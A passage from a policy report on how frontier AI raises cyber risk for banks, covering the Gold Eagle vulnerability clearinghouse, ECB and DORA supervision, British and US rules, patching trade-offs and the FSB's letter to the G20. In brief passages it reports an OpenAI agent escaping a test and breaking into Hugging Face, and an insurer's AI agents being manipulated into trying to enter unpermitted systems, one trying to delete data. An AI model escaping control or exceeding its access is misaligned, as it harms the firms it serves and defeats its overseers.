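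The maintainers still have to write the patch. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency then tries to have everyone involved publish at the same time, so that users learn of the flaw and the fix together. Gold Eagle is meant to pass this information quickly to software suppliers, government agencies and operators of critical systems. Like other users, the bank that found the flaw then has to test and install the patch.

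### What removing duplicates would achieve

Consider a bank that learns of 200 serious flaws a month and can repair 120. The other 80 join a queue, which reaches 480 after six months. If 30% of the reports are duplicates and Gold Eagle removes them, the bank receives 140 a month, and only 120 are waiting after six months. With *d* as the share of duplicates, the number waiting is

$$B = 6\,[\,200(1-d)-120\,],$$

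so the queue would stop growing only if 40% of the reports were duplicates.

| Situation | Added to the queue each month | Waiting after six months |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicates removed, 120 repairs a month | 80 | 480 |
| 30% of reports removed as duplicates | 20 | 120 |
| 4.4% of reports removed as duplicates | About 71 | About 427 |
| No duplicates removed, but 180 repairs a month | 20 | 120 |

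The third row uses a real figure from VulnCheck, which found that Anthropic had marked about 4.4% of its findings as duplicates. The share should be higher for a clearinghouse that receives reports from many finders, but nobody has published the figure for Gold Eagle.

The calculation also assumes that a duplicate takes the bank as much work as a new flaw. If the bank's engineers already recognise duplicates and close them in minutes, the real backlog is only 120 different flaws, and Gold Eagle would shorten the list without making the bank much safer. Software makers probably gain more because they receive the raw reports, whereas a bank usually hears of a flaw after someone has given it an identifier, a step that removes many duplicates.

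### What it cannot speed up

A shorter list leaves the bank's repair capacity unchanged. Some evidence on this comes from CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Verizon found that organisations had fully repaired these flaws in only 26% of cases. Anyone could look them up, so a lack of shared information was not the main obstacle. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that repair times had also lengthened.

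Writing patches is slow too. VulnCheck counted nearly 12,000 findings that Anthropic had added since September, but only 15 more that it had marked as fixed. Some repairs may not have been recorded yet, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Sorting reports faster could even lengthen a maintainer's queue if more genuine flaws arrived each week.

Gold Eagle may also have a backlog. Moussouris warned in August that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait weeks or months before anyone examined them. People who find flaws and know this have a reason to report them directly to the software's maker, which Lorenc expects most people to do anyway.

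Coordinating searches has similar limits. If two companies are about to spend thousands of dollars having models search the same program, Gold Eagle can point one to a different program. It has no influence over researchers who don't take part, so Moussouris expects the main saving to come from government agencies that would otherwise search the same code.

Gold Eagle could still help before a patch exists. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the security company Mandiant reported in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. During those days a bank can switch off the affected feature or block certain traffic, if someone tells it what to do. Small institutions would benefit most from this advice because they seldom have staff who could work it out themselves.

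### Why firms keep quiet

A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a dated record that it knew about the problem. If thieves later use the flaw, customers or shareholders could cite the report in a lawsuit, and a supervisor could ask why the repair took so long. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cyber security lawyer warns that giving Gold Eagle information about vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

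Shane Barney, a former head of security at a US government agency, thinks firms will be most reluctant to share a flaw that has no fix yet. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Barney points to the attack on the software company SolarWinds as a lesson in the risks of deciding what to disclose and when. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its head of security in 2023 over their public statements on security, and dropped the case two years later. A security chief who remembers that case may want a lawyer to read every report before the firm shares it, which takes time when an exploit can be ready within hours.

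A contract may also restrict what a bank can share, for example if the bank has promised to keep details of a supplier's product confidential. Charfoos, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, advise firms to check for such restrictions before they share anything. Sharing could also damage a bank's reputation, since news that it has many serious flaws could frighten customers, even if the bank found them only because it searched harder than its competitors.

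Free riding would be a problem even without these risks. Suppose that preparing a report costs a bank $40,000 in staff time and legal advice. The report saves that bank $10,000 in expected losses and saves each of 100 other banks $2,000. Together the banks gain $170,000 after the cost of the report, but the reporting bank loses $30,000. Each bank would prefer that another do the work, so the report may never be written.

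This problem is smaller for flaws in a supplier's software, because the bank needs the supplier's patch and cannot get one without telling someone about the flaw. It is greater for details of an attack, or for a flaw the bank can work around by itself. Gold Eagle is therefore likely to receive better information about flaws in shared products than about how attackers got into a particular bank.

Pressure from supervisors might persuade some banks to take part. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor says supervisors may eventually treat participation, or at least attention to Gold Eagle's information, as part of sound risk management. Banks would then find it harder to ignore a warning, but they might also become more careful about what they put in writing.

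### What the law protects

The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Lawyers often call it CISA, but it is separate from the agency of that name. The Act protects firms from liability when they share information about cyber threats and defences with the government or with one another. It also gives them some protection from competition law and regulatory enforcement, and keeps the information confidential, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

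The Act's definition of threat information includes software vulnerabilities, so the report in the payment library example would probably qualify. Wiley Rein still recommends that firms get legal advice if they are unsure whether the Act covers everything they do through Gold Eagle, and suggests that contracts could fill any gaps. The protection applies to the sharing itself, so it would probably not help a bank that reported a flaw in its own system, left it unfixed for months and then lost customers' money through it.

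Congress has kept the Act in force only through short extensions. The latest runs until 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration also wants a ten-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

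A House spending bill introduced on 8 December would extend the Act again, to 19 March 2027. Matishak (2026) adds in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years. Paul is due to give up the chair when Democrats take over the committee in the new year, which may make a longer renewal easier. Until a longer renewal passes, a bank's lawyers have to check whether the Act is in force before they approve a report, and a bank that shares information during a lapse cannot rely on its protection.

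### One store of unrepaired flaws

A database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to criminals and foreign spies. Moussouris calls it a "bug jackpot", because an intruder could get from one place what would otherwise require breaking into a thousand organisations. Stolen reports might also save the thief the work of finding and confirming each flaw. If a report included a working exploit, the thief could use it immediately against any bank running the flawed software.

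The government's security record gives people who find software flaws reason to hesitate before reporting them. Luta Security notes that CISA left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months. Banks may also judge how carefully the Treasury handles secrets by the November breach of FinCEN, one of its bureaus. No public evidence connects that breach with Gold Eagle, whose reports go through a platform at Carnegie Mellon.

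Some finders may also worry about the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and could use an unrepaired flaw to do so. SC Media noted in July that the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data. Publishing which agencies can read a report before the flaw is fixed, and whether they may use it for spying, would help finders decide whether to trust the system.

These objections don't rule out a clearinghouse, since CERT/CC, large software makers and Anthropic were already collecting reports of unrepaired flaws. Gold Eagle could limit the damage from a theft by deleting exploits once the software's maker has them, or by storing them separately from the descriptions. It would still need to keep enough technical detail for analysts to recognise duplicates. Fast repairs offer the best protection, because a stolen report is much less useful to an attacker after users have installed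 the patch.

### FS-ISAC and the private alternatives

Banks could share warnings through FS-ISAC long before Gold Eagle. FS-ISAC accepts banks, insurers, exchanges, payment firms and some of their suppliers as members. It says it gives them threat intelligence, support during serious incidents, and exercises. The two bodies overlap but have different strengths.

| | Gold Eagle | FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
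| Who can contribute | Anyone, through VINCE | Member firms |
| Main subject | Flaws in software used across the economy | Threats to financial firms |
| Who benefits | Software makers and all users of a patch | Mainly members |
| Help during an attack | No, firms use other channels | Yes |

FS-ISAC can limit free riding by restricting information to its members, although a member may still take more than it gives. Members also face similar attacks and can describe them in terms that other banks understand. In April, FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* urged members to work with other institutions and suppliers to find flaws and test fixes before disclosure. If several banks test a patch together, each has less to do when the flaw becomes public. But FS-ISAC has no special standing with the volunteers who maintain open-source code, and a private warning among banks does not help other users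 of the same library.

The Sharing Act also protects exchanges between private firms, so a lapse creates legal risk for FS-ISAC members too. Gold Eagle involves the government, which can combine reports from many industries with its knowledge of what foreign attackers want. A bank would sensibly use both, reporting flaws in shared software to the maker or Gold Eagle and attacks on financial firms to FS-ISAC.

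Several private schemes already coordinate repairs to open-source software. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Chainguard runs Athena, whose partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through a service called Lightwell. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software company Corridor, sees no need for government involvement and would rather see CISA's staff and its relationships with industry rebuilt. His objection is strongest for large firms that already belong to a private scheme, since a small bank or a hospital may have nobody but the government to tell it which patch matters.

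Too many schemes could bring back the duplicate reports that Gold Eagle was supposed to remove. If one finder tells Akrites about a flaw and another tells Gold Eagle about the same flaw, the maintainer may receive two reports unless the schemes compare them. Lorenc hopes the schemes will work together, and expects finders to follow a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Gold Eagle had not published such a flowchart when it launched.

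### No published results

By early December 2026, almost five months after the launch, there were no known public figures for how many reports Gold Eagle had handled, how many flaws software makers had fixed as a result, or how long the repairs took. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. VulnCheck's counts cover Anthropic's findings and do not measure Gold Eagle's results.

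Moussouris had urged the government to measure repair rates, the time to a patch and the return of old flaws before the programme changed them. Old VINCE cases might still provide a baseline. Counting the flaws fixed would not be enough, because software makers might have fixed most of them anyway. For banks, the most useful figure would be the time from the first report of a flaw to the day they install the patch. If Gold Eagle cut the time spent sorting reports by a week but banks still took two months to install the patches, it would have removed only a small part of the delay.

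## What supervisors ask of banks in the euro area, Britain and the United States

Gold Eagle can tell banks that a patch exists, but pressing them to install it falls to supervisors. The ECB made the most specific demand of 2026, giving the large banks it supervises until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. By early December it had not published its findings on those plans. British and American authorities relied more on public statements, existing rules and guidance. Banks in all three places still have to choose between testing a patch and installing it quickly.

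### What the ECB asked for

The ECB demanded plans for defending against AI-enabled cyber threats in a letter to 110 banks on 7 July, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026). Claudia Buch, the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, sent the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), to the banks' chief executives. It made boards and senior managers mainly responsible for the response. Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who was responsible, and deadlines.

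A bank first has to identify what it runs, including software bought from suppliers and the open-source components inside it, and then rank its systems. Buch suggests starting with perimeter technologies, the equipment between the bank's network and the internet, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Cloud systems and the bank's own data centres can follow, with particular attention to critical internal systems and security tools. The South Korean attacks support this order, because the intruder got in through neglected websites. But the thieves in India changed payment records and approval settings, so a bank that fixed only its outer defences would still be exposed to anyone who got past them.

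In the short term, banks should install more patches and do so faster, watch their logs and network traffic more closely, and check that suppliers are ready for more frequent repairs. In the longer term, they should replace old systems, divide their networks, practise recovery and exchange information about attacks. Buch also wants boards to check whether their banks have enough staff for this work.

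To give banks time for this work, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections and to less urgent repairs case by case. The people who answer a supervisor's questions are often the ones who have to fix the systems, so this may help more than further advice. HSBC, a British bank, similarly put non-mandatory system changes on hold in December, according to a headline in EconoTimes, which also published *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks*.

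Buch suggests that banks use AI-based scanning "where appropriate", after assessing the risks and with people overseeing it, but she does not require them to use a frontier model. ActuIA's *AI & Banks*, written while banks were waiting for Mythos Preview, objected that the ECB was pressing banks to defend themselves but could not get them the model. That objection was fair in May, but it weakened as comparable models went on sale and Anthropic opened its programme to applicants. Developers still decide who can use the least restricted models.

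Much of what the ECB asked for repeated earlier requests. Its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), which reports on its annual review of each bank, had already told banks to step up repairs to their cyber defences and supplier arrangements. The 2026 review still found deficiencies at 92% of lenders, Walker reported. Some of those banks may have improved during the year, but the figure suggests that banks do not fix weaknesses quickly just because a supervisor has pointed them out. In July Buch told banks to deal with open findings "without delay", including those from a 2024 cyber stress test.

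### What the review has found

On 9 November the ECB told the Eurogroup, the meeting of euro area finance ministers, that it was assessing the plans. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) promises feedback on good practices but contains no findings. Buch gave much the same account on 7 December, according to EconoTimes. The 92% figure comes from the annual review, so it does not measure the quality of the plans.

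The ECB is comparing all the plans with one another in what it calls a horizontal analysis. This could reveal risks that no single bank can see. For example, if sixty banks each describe the same small supplier as essential, that supplier is a danger to the system even if each bank has managed its own contract sensibly. Joint Supervisory Teams will also discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

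Banks will get the conclusions, but it is unclear how much the public will see. Publishing one bank's weaknesses would help attackers. The ECB could, with much less risk, publish how many of the 110 banks can patch an urgent flaw within three days. Repeating the count a year later would show whether the exercise had changed anything.

On 19 November the ECB (2026) announced that it was keeping capital requirements broadly stable for 2027 and focusing its priorities on financial and operational resilience. Banks in general will therefore not have to hold much more capital in response to this threat. More capital could absorb the losses from an attack but could not restart a payment system. The main pressure on a bank that is slow to respond will come from its supervisory team.

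### How DORA supports the demand

The letter is based on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks and most other financial firms since January 2025. In the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), the EU's three financial authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs) likewise described possible measures under existing law and did not propose new rules.

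Under DORA's rules on risk management, a bank must keep an inventory of its systems, protect and monitor them, and be able to restore them. It must also design its network so that it can cut off part of it immediately during an attack. The board has final responsibility for managing the risk. Several of the requests in the ECB's letter are therefore already legal duties, and the ECB is mainly asking banks to carry them out faster.

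DORA also requires banks to report major incidents. The first report is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware of it. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later. These deadlines are short for a security team in the middle of an attack, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took just over five hours, so a supervisor could receive the first report after the intruder had finished. Reporting threats that have not caused an incident is voluntary, so the ECB has the same problem as Gold Eagle in learning about flaws early.

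Banks must test the systems behind their most important services at least once a year. Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years, in which specialists imitate real attackers against live systems. At the rate of improvement that AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete would double more than seven times between two such tests, so a good result could soon be out of date. A bank could run smaller tests with AI models in between if it can control what the models do on live systems.

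The supplier register can miss open-source components because it lists contracts, and a bank has no contract for a library its programmers downloaded for free. The ECB's request to identify open-source components partly fills this gap. DORA also prescribes terms for contracts with technology suppliers, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* points out. Buch wants banks to include rapid repairs in these contracts. A large bank may get such terms from a small supplier, but a small bank has little chance of changing a cloud company's standard contract.

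DORA provides direct oversight of the most important suppliers. The EU authorities designate critical providers, and one of these authorities examines each provider and recommends improvements. It can fine a provider that withholds information, but its security recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, bank supervisors can make banks stop using a provider, though a bank that runs its systems there may be unable to leave quickly.

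Outside providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks, EconoTimes reports. That share doesn't reflect how many banks each incident could affect, so it may understate the case for a separate regime for these providers.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's rules focus on the services customers need. Banks must identify their important business services, such as making payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest disruption the service could suffer before causing intolerable harm. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. A bank that sets a one-day limit for payments but needs three days to rebuild the system must find another way to make payments or rebuild faster. A board can judge more clearly from these limits than from a patching target whether customers would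 be safe, but a bank can still set a generous limit or plan for too mild an attack.

The British authorities' joint statement in May left much of the technical detail to others. The NCSC published advice on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", and the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, the forum for firms and authorities, issued guidance on frontier AI in June. Buch listed all of these as references for euro area banks, so Britain and the euro area differ more in how they enforce the advice than in the advice itself. The ECB can compare a bank's conduct with the plan the bank submitted.

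Britain also has a regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. HM Treasury designates them, normally after advice from the regulators. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the services these suppliers provide to financial firms and direct them to take action. These powers go further than the recommendations under DORA but cover only designated suppliers.

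In the United States, federal bank regulators rely heavily on examinations and guidance. Their 2023 guidance on third parties, for example, covers how to choose a supplier, monitor it and end the contract. Guidance does not have the force of law, but an examiner may ask a bank that ignores it to explain why. A separate, binding rule requires a bank to tell its regulator about a sufficiently serious incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred.

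The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency added a framework for banks' own use of AI in November 2026, whereas the ECB's letter is mainly about attackers' use. The two subjects overlap when a bank gives an AI agent access to its systems to look for flaws, because an intruder who took control of the agent would have the same access. A bank that adopts AI quickly for defence therefore also needs a way to limit the tool and switch it off.

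American supervision may change further. In early December, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation was seeking comments on an overhaul of its technology examinations, according to a headline on Data Governance Signal.

| | Euro area | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach to frontier AI attacks in 2026 | Plans from large banks by 31 October | Joint statement to firms of all sizes, with technical guidance | Meeting with the largest banks, then guidance and examinations |
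| First report of a serious incident | Within 4 hours of classifying it, and 24 hours of becoming aware | Promptly, under a general duty to inform supervisors | Within 36 hours of determining that it qualifies |
| Power over important suppliers | EU authorities examine designated providers and make recommendations | Regulators set rules for designated suppliers and can direct them | Regulators can examine certain services performed for banks |

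The American approach leaves banks more freedom, which is useful when nobody knows which defences will work best, but outsiders have a harder time telling whether banks have acted. The ECB's approach creates a record for each bank, though staff may spend the autumn writing a plan instead of repairing systems.

### When to test a patch and when to hurry

Buch asks for rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability", without giving a number of days. A simple calculation shows why no single number would suit every flaw. Suppose that a bank can install a patch at once, with a 2% chance of causing an outage, or test it for ten days, which cuts that chance to 0.5%. While it is testing, an attacker has a daily chance *q* of getting in through the flaw. If an outage and a successful attack are equally harmful, the cost of waiting, measured as a chance of harm, is about

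$$0.5\% + \left[1-(1-q)^{10}\right].$$

| Daily chance of attack | Cost of patching at once | Cost of waiting ten days | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2% | About 1.0% | Wait |
| 0.1% | 2% | About 1.5% | Wait |
| 0.15% | 2% | About 2.0% | Nearly equal |
| 1% | 2% | About 10% | Patch at once |

At 0.1% a day the bank should test the patch, and at 1% it should install it immediately. Frontier models can move a flaw from the second row to the last within a day of the patch appearing. A bank that keeps its old ten-day rule would then be taking five times the risk it would take by patching at once.

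The assumption of equal harm is generous to waiting. An outage may last a few hours, while an intruder may steal data or alter accounts. If an attack is *k* times as harmful as an outage, waiting is better only when

$$k\left[1-(1-q)^{10}\right] < 1.5\%.$$

At a daily attack risk of 0.1%, patching at once is the better choice if an attack would be at least about one and a half times as harmful as an outage. If an attack would be ten times as harmful, the bank should wait only if the daily risk is below roughly 0.015%. For a payment system on a busy day, though, an outage could be more harmful than an attack.

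A bank can also make waiting safer by blocking some internet traffic. If this cuts the daily chance of attack from 1% to 0.1%, the bank can reasonably take the ten days to test the patch, at a total risk of about 1.5% plus any inconvenience from the block. It might instead install the patch at once on a few exposed machines and watch them before updating the rest. Supervisors have another reason to favour gradual installation, because if every bank installs the same faulty patch on the same morning, their outages will coincide, as they did in the CrowdStrike failure.

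Banks do not know the daily chance of attack, and it changes. A bank should patch faster when there is evidence that someone is already exploiting the flaw or that the affected machine faces the internet. WannaCry showed that patches work once installed, but most of the intrusions CrowdStrike detected came through legitimate accounts and trusted systems. The login checks and limits on staff access that Buch recommends address these intrusions.

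### Containing an intruder

Buch advises banks to assume that someone will get through their outer defences. Segmentation limits the damage by dividing the network into parts with controlled connections between them. A computer in the marketing department, for instance, should have no direct connection to the payment system. Micro-segmentation applies the same idea to individual programs or machines. Under zero-trust principles, a system repeatedly checks each user, device and program, even when a request comes from inside the bank.

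Suppose an intruder has to cross three internal boundaries to reach the payment system, and each independently has a 50% chance of stopping the attempt. The intruder succeeds one time in eight. But if one administrator's account opens all three, stealing that account may be enough, and the extra boundaries add little protection. Banks therefore have to separate administrator accounts as well as networks.

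The evidence that banks can contain cyberattacks is encouraging but limited. In November 2023, ransomware hit the American brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its settlement of US government bond trades. The brokerage disconnected the affected systems. Its systems ran separately from its parent's, and the attack did not reach ICBC's head office or New York branch. This is only one case, and the brokerage itself still had serious trouble.

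The Zero Energy results suggest that separation alone is not enough. The network's separate account systems did not stop either Astra model, although the misconfigured router and the lack of a security team made the task easier. Segmentation is likely to work best when it delays an intruder long enough for someone to notice, which is why the ECB also asks for better monitoring.

### Recovering from clean copies

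If containment fails, the bank needs a copy of its systems and data that the attacker has not touched. An ordinary standby system may not be enough, because it copies every change within seconds, including a deletion or a false balance. At the shipping company Maersk, the machines that managed logins across the network acted as copies of one another, and the NotPetya attack wiped all but one of them in 2017. Maersk rebuilt from the remaining machine, in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had disconnected it.

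DORA requires banks to restore data on systems physically and logically separate from the ones that failed. Banks in the American scheme Sheltered Harbor save customers' account data each night in a common format and keep it in an isolated store.

Even a separate copy may be infected. If an intruder entered sixty days ago and the bank keeps daily copies for thirty days, every copy could contain the intruder's programs. The bank then has to rebuild its software from trusted originals and restore only the data. If it restores Monday's accounts on Thursday, it also has to reconstruct three days of payments from records held elsewhere, such as by the payment system and other banks. Before reconnecting, it must fix the flaw that let the intruder in, or the intruder can return.

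It is well established that clean copies of data help banks recover from ransomware and destructive attacks, though they do nothing about stolen data. It is less certain that banks can restore them in time. In the ECB's 2024 stress test, 109 banks answered questions about a hypothetical attack that damaged the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them also had to run a recovery test. The ECB concluded that banks had recovery arrangements but needed to improve them. For most of the banks, the result depended largely on their own answers, and the test came before AI models could take over a network alone.

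### Exercises across the whole sector

A bank practising alone can test how it restores its own systems, but not what happens when ten banks try to restore theirs on the same day. Buch recommends exercise scenarios with very fast attacks, widespread use of zero-days, destroyed data, or the failure of a supplier or cloud service. Participants would have to decide, for example, who may extend the deadline for the day's payments, which banks get outside specialists first, and what to tell customers.

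In 2018 the ECB ran an exercise called UNITAS, in which payment systems and other market infrastructures discussed an attack that had corrupted their data. British firms and authorities hold the SIMEX exercises, and the US Treasury has worked with industry on the Hamilton series. Such exercises can reveal that two institutions are relying on the same backup, or that nobody knows who has the authority to stop a payment system. Little public evidence shows whether they reduce losses in a real attack. The organisers also choose the scenario, so participants may prepare for a slower attacker than the one they will face.

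### Can supervisors reach AI developers?

For now, supervisors can oversee AI developers mainly as suppliers to banks. The EU's first list of critical providers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Those cloud companies also sell access to AI models, so the authorities can examine some of the services through which banks use the models. The EU authorities or HM Treasury might designate a developer if it became important enough to banks. American regulators can examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but it is less clear that selling access to a general-purpose model would count as one of those services.

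These powers cover whether a supplier's service is safe and dependable for the banks that buy it. They would be useful if a government order switched off a model that banks relied on, as happened in June. They do not let a bank supervisor decide who else may use the model or what safeguards it must have. When an attacker downloads an open-weight model, there is also no supplier for the supervisor to examine.

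The ESRB has asked AI providers to join software makers, banks and authorities in a coordinated response, but their participation is voluntary. Whether the law should impose duties on AI providers is a wider dispute. For now, a supervisor who learns that a new model can break into well-defended networks can tell banks to prepare, but cannot delay the model's release until the banks are ready.

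## The Financial Stability Board's letter to the G20: coordination across borders

A bank supervisor's powers usually end at the national border, but banks depend on software, AI models and payments that cross it. On 31 August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised this problem as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. Financial authorities have a fair chance of agreeing on how to report attacks and practise for them, but they are much less likely to agree on who may release or use a model.

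### Why the FSB cannot give orders

The G20 created the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks that could spread between countries. According to an FSB press release (2026), its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions and groups of regulators. It also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through regional groups. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that its decisions are not legally binding.

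An FSB recommendation therefore takes effect only if a country's own lawmakers or supervisors adopt it. This can work, but it is slow. Most large economies have written the international capital rules for banks into law, although those rules are not binding either. G20 members agreed the last parts of the rules, known as Basel III, in 2017, and some were still putting them into effect in September 2026. An interim FSB review (2025) found that countries had not carried out G20 reforms fully, on time and consistently. AI models improve much faster than that, so even a fairly quick reform could arrive late.

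### What Bailey asked for

In his two-page letter, Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the financial system. He said the technology could change the speed, scale and cost of attacks and undermine confidence in the whole system, especially because so many firms depend on a few technology suppliers (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). The month before the letter, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

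Bailey wrote that many countries have no procedures for managing how developers build, release and deploy frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He asked governments to support safe and responsible release, and the FSB (2026) adds that this should happen "on a global basis". Most of the FSB's members regulate financial firms and have no say over AI developers. Finance ministers are a sensible audience for the request because they can take it to the rest of their governments.

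Bailey asked banks and their suppliers to get better at managing software flaws and recovering from attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that he told them to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. He also warned that faster patching could cause problems if banks did not adapt their testing.

The most demanding request was that firms be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed on them. A bank would have to reinstall the operating systems, then the system that manages logins, then its banking programs, and then load its data from a clean copy. The work can stall at the start if the passwords, instructions and backup software were on the machines the attacker wiped.

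The speed of recovery matters as much as having backup copies. If an attacker wipes 10,000 servers, a bank that can rebuild 200 a day needs 50 days, while one that has automated the work and can rebuild 2,000 a day needs five. Few banks could keep their customers through the 50 days. Martin reports that Britain's National Risk Register includes a worst case, meant for planning and not as a forecast, in which attackers overwrite the data on financial infrastructure and recovery takes years.

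The letter also covered the dangers of borrowing to invest in shares and of high prices for AI-related investments. Bailey feared that one large shock, or several together, could set off many of these weaknesses at once, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). A cyberattack could be such a shock.

### What the G20 agreed

The ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026) reports that they could not adopt a joint statement because China objected to parts of the text. The United States, which held the presidency, issued a chair's statement instead.

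The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair's Statement* (2026) contains little on Bailey's main subject. Ministers welcomed investment in AI, recognised "the importance of addressing risks", including risks to finance, and supported using AI to strengthen cyber resilience. They did not mention frontier models or how developers release them. The omission is weak evidence that they rejected his request, because officials usually negotiate such texts in advance and the FSB published the letter on the day the meeting began.

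In the statement, ministers also called on countries to keep large-value payment systems open for longer. This would speed up payments between time zones, but it would leave operators fewer hours to install patches without interrupting payments.

The FSB's later work was mostly about how financial firms use AI. Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before a meeting in Bangkok, and presented reports that the US presidency had requested. One was the final version of the FSB's sound practices for adopting AI. Safe AI adoption will stay on the FSB's agenda in 2027, according to the press release reproduced in Basar (2026), *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*.

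DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 voluntary practices. They include keeping records of where a firm uses AI, having people supervise it, testing it regularly, and planning for the loss of an outside AI provider. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. This is a warning for banks that want to give agents access to their networks to look for flaws. But the practices do little to protect against attackers who use a model that no bank has bought.

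The practices may still influence banks, because supervisors can copy them into their own guidance. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expects supervisors to do so and advises firms to compare their own arrangements with the practices. GFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms, told the FSB in July that firms do not want the practices to become detailed rules.

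### What one country cannot do alone

A supervisor can tell a bank to demand better terms from a foreign supplier, but it usually cannot inspect that supplier. The EU has more leverage because its market is large. Under DORA, banks in the EU can keep using a foreign supplier that the EU designates as critical only if the supplier sets up a subsidiary there. A small country that imposed the same condition might lose the supplier.

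Central banks already share such oversight of Swift, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks around the world. Belgium's central bank leads the work, and other major central banks take part. A similar arrangement might work for a cloud company, though Swift exists to serve banks and a cloud company has many other customers.

A government has less control over models developed abroad, so delaying a release at home gains time only until attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Because open-weight models follow the frontier closely, the United States could gain perhaps four to seven months by acting alone. A year's delay would achieve little more unless developers in other countries, especially China, also delayed their releases. Countries without leading developers cannot gain even those first few months by themselves.

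A theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how an attack can exploit cross-border payments. Hackers used the bank's access to Swift to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to transfer almost $1 billion. The New York Fed carried out only some of them, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The timing helped the thieves. Weekends in Dhaka and New York overlap by only one day, and the following Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines, so the receiving bank was closed when Bangladesh's requests to stop the money arrived.

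Swift then introduced security rules for all its users and let banks check whether the institutions they deal with comply. Swift, a private network, could do this more easily than the FSB because banks need it to make international payments.

### One attack and ten authorities

Suppose an American company runs software that prepares international payments for banks in France, Britain, the United States and Kenya. An intruder uses a zero-day to break into the company's systems and starts changing the account numbers on payments. The banks notice at different times and have different rules to follow.

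| Who reports | To whom | Deadline, in Paris time |
|---|---|---|
| French bank, which classifies the incident as major at 11:00 on Monday | France's banking supervisor, which passes the report to the ECB | 15:00 on Monday |
| British bank | PRA and FCA | Promptly, with no fixed hour |
| American bank, which decides at 18:00 on Monday that the incident qualifies | Its federal regulator | 06:00 on Wednesday |
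| Kenyan bank | Central Bank of Kenya | Set by Kenyan rules |
| The software company | Its American bank customers | As soon as possible |

Six financial authorities would receive reports, and the four countries' cyber security agencies would also need to know. The ECB could receive the French report on Monday afternoon, more than a day before the American bank's deadline. As in the Indian attacks, the money could be gone within hours, before some of these authorities had heard about the attack.

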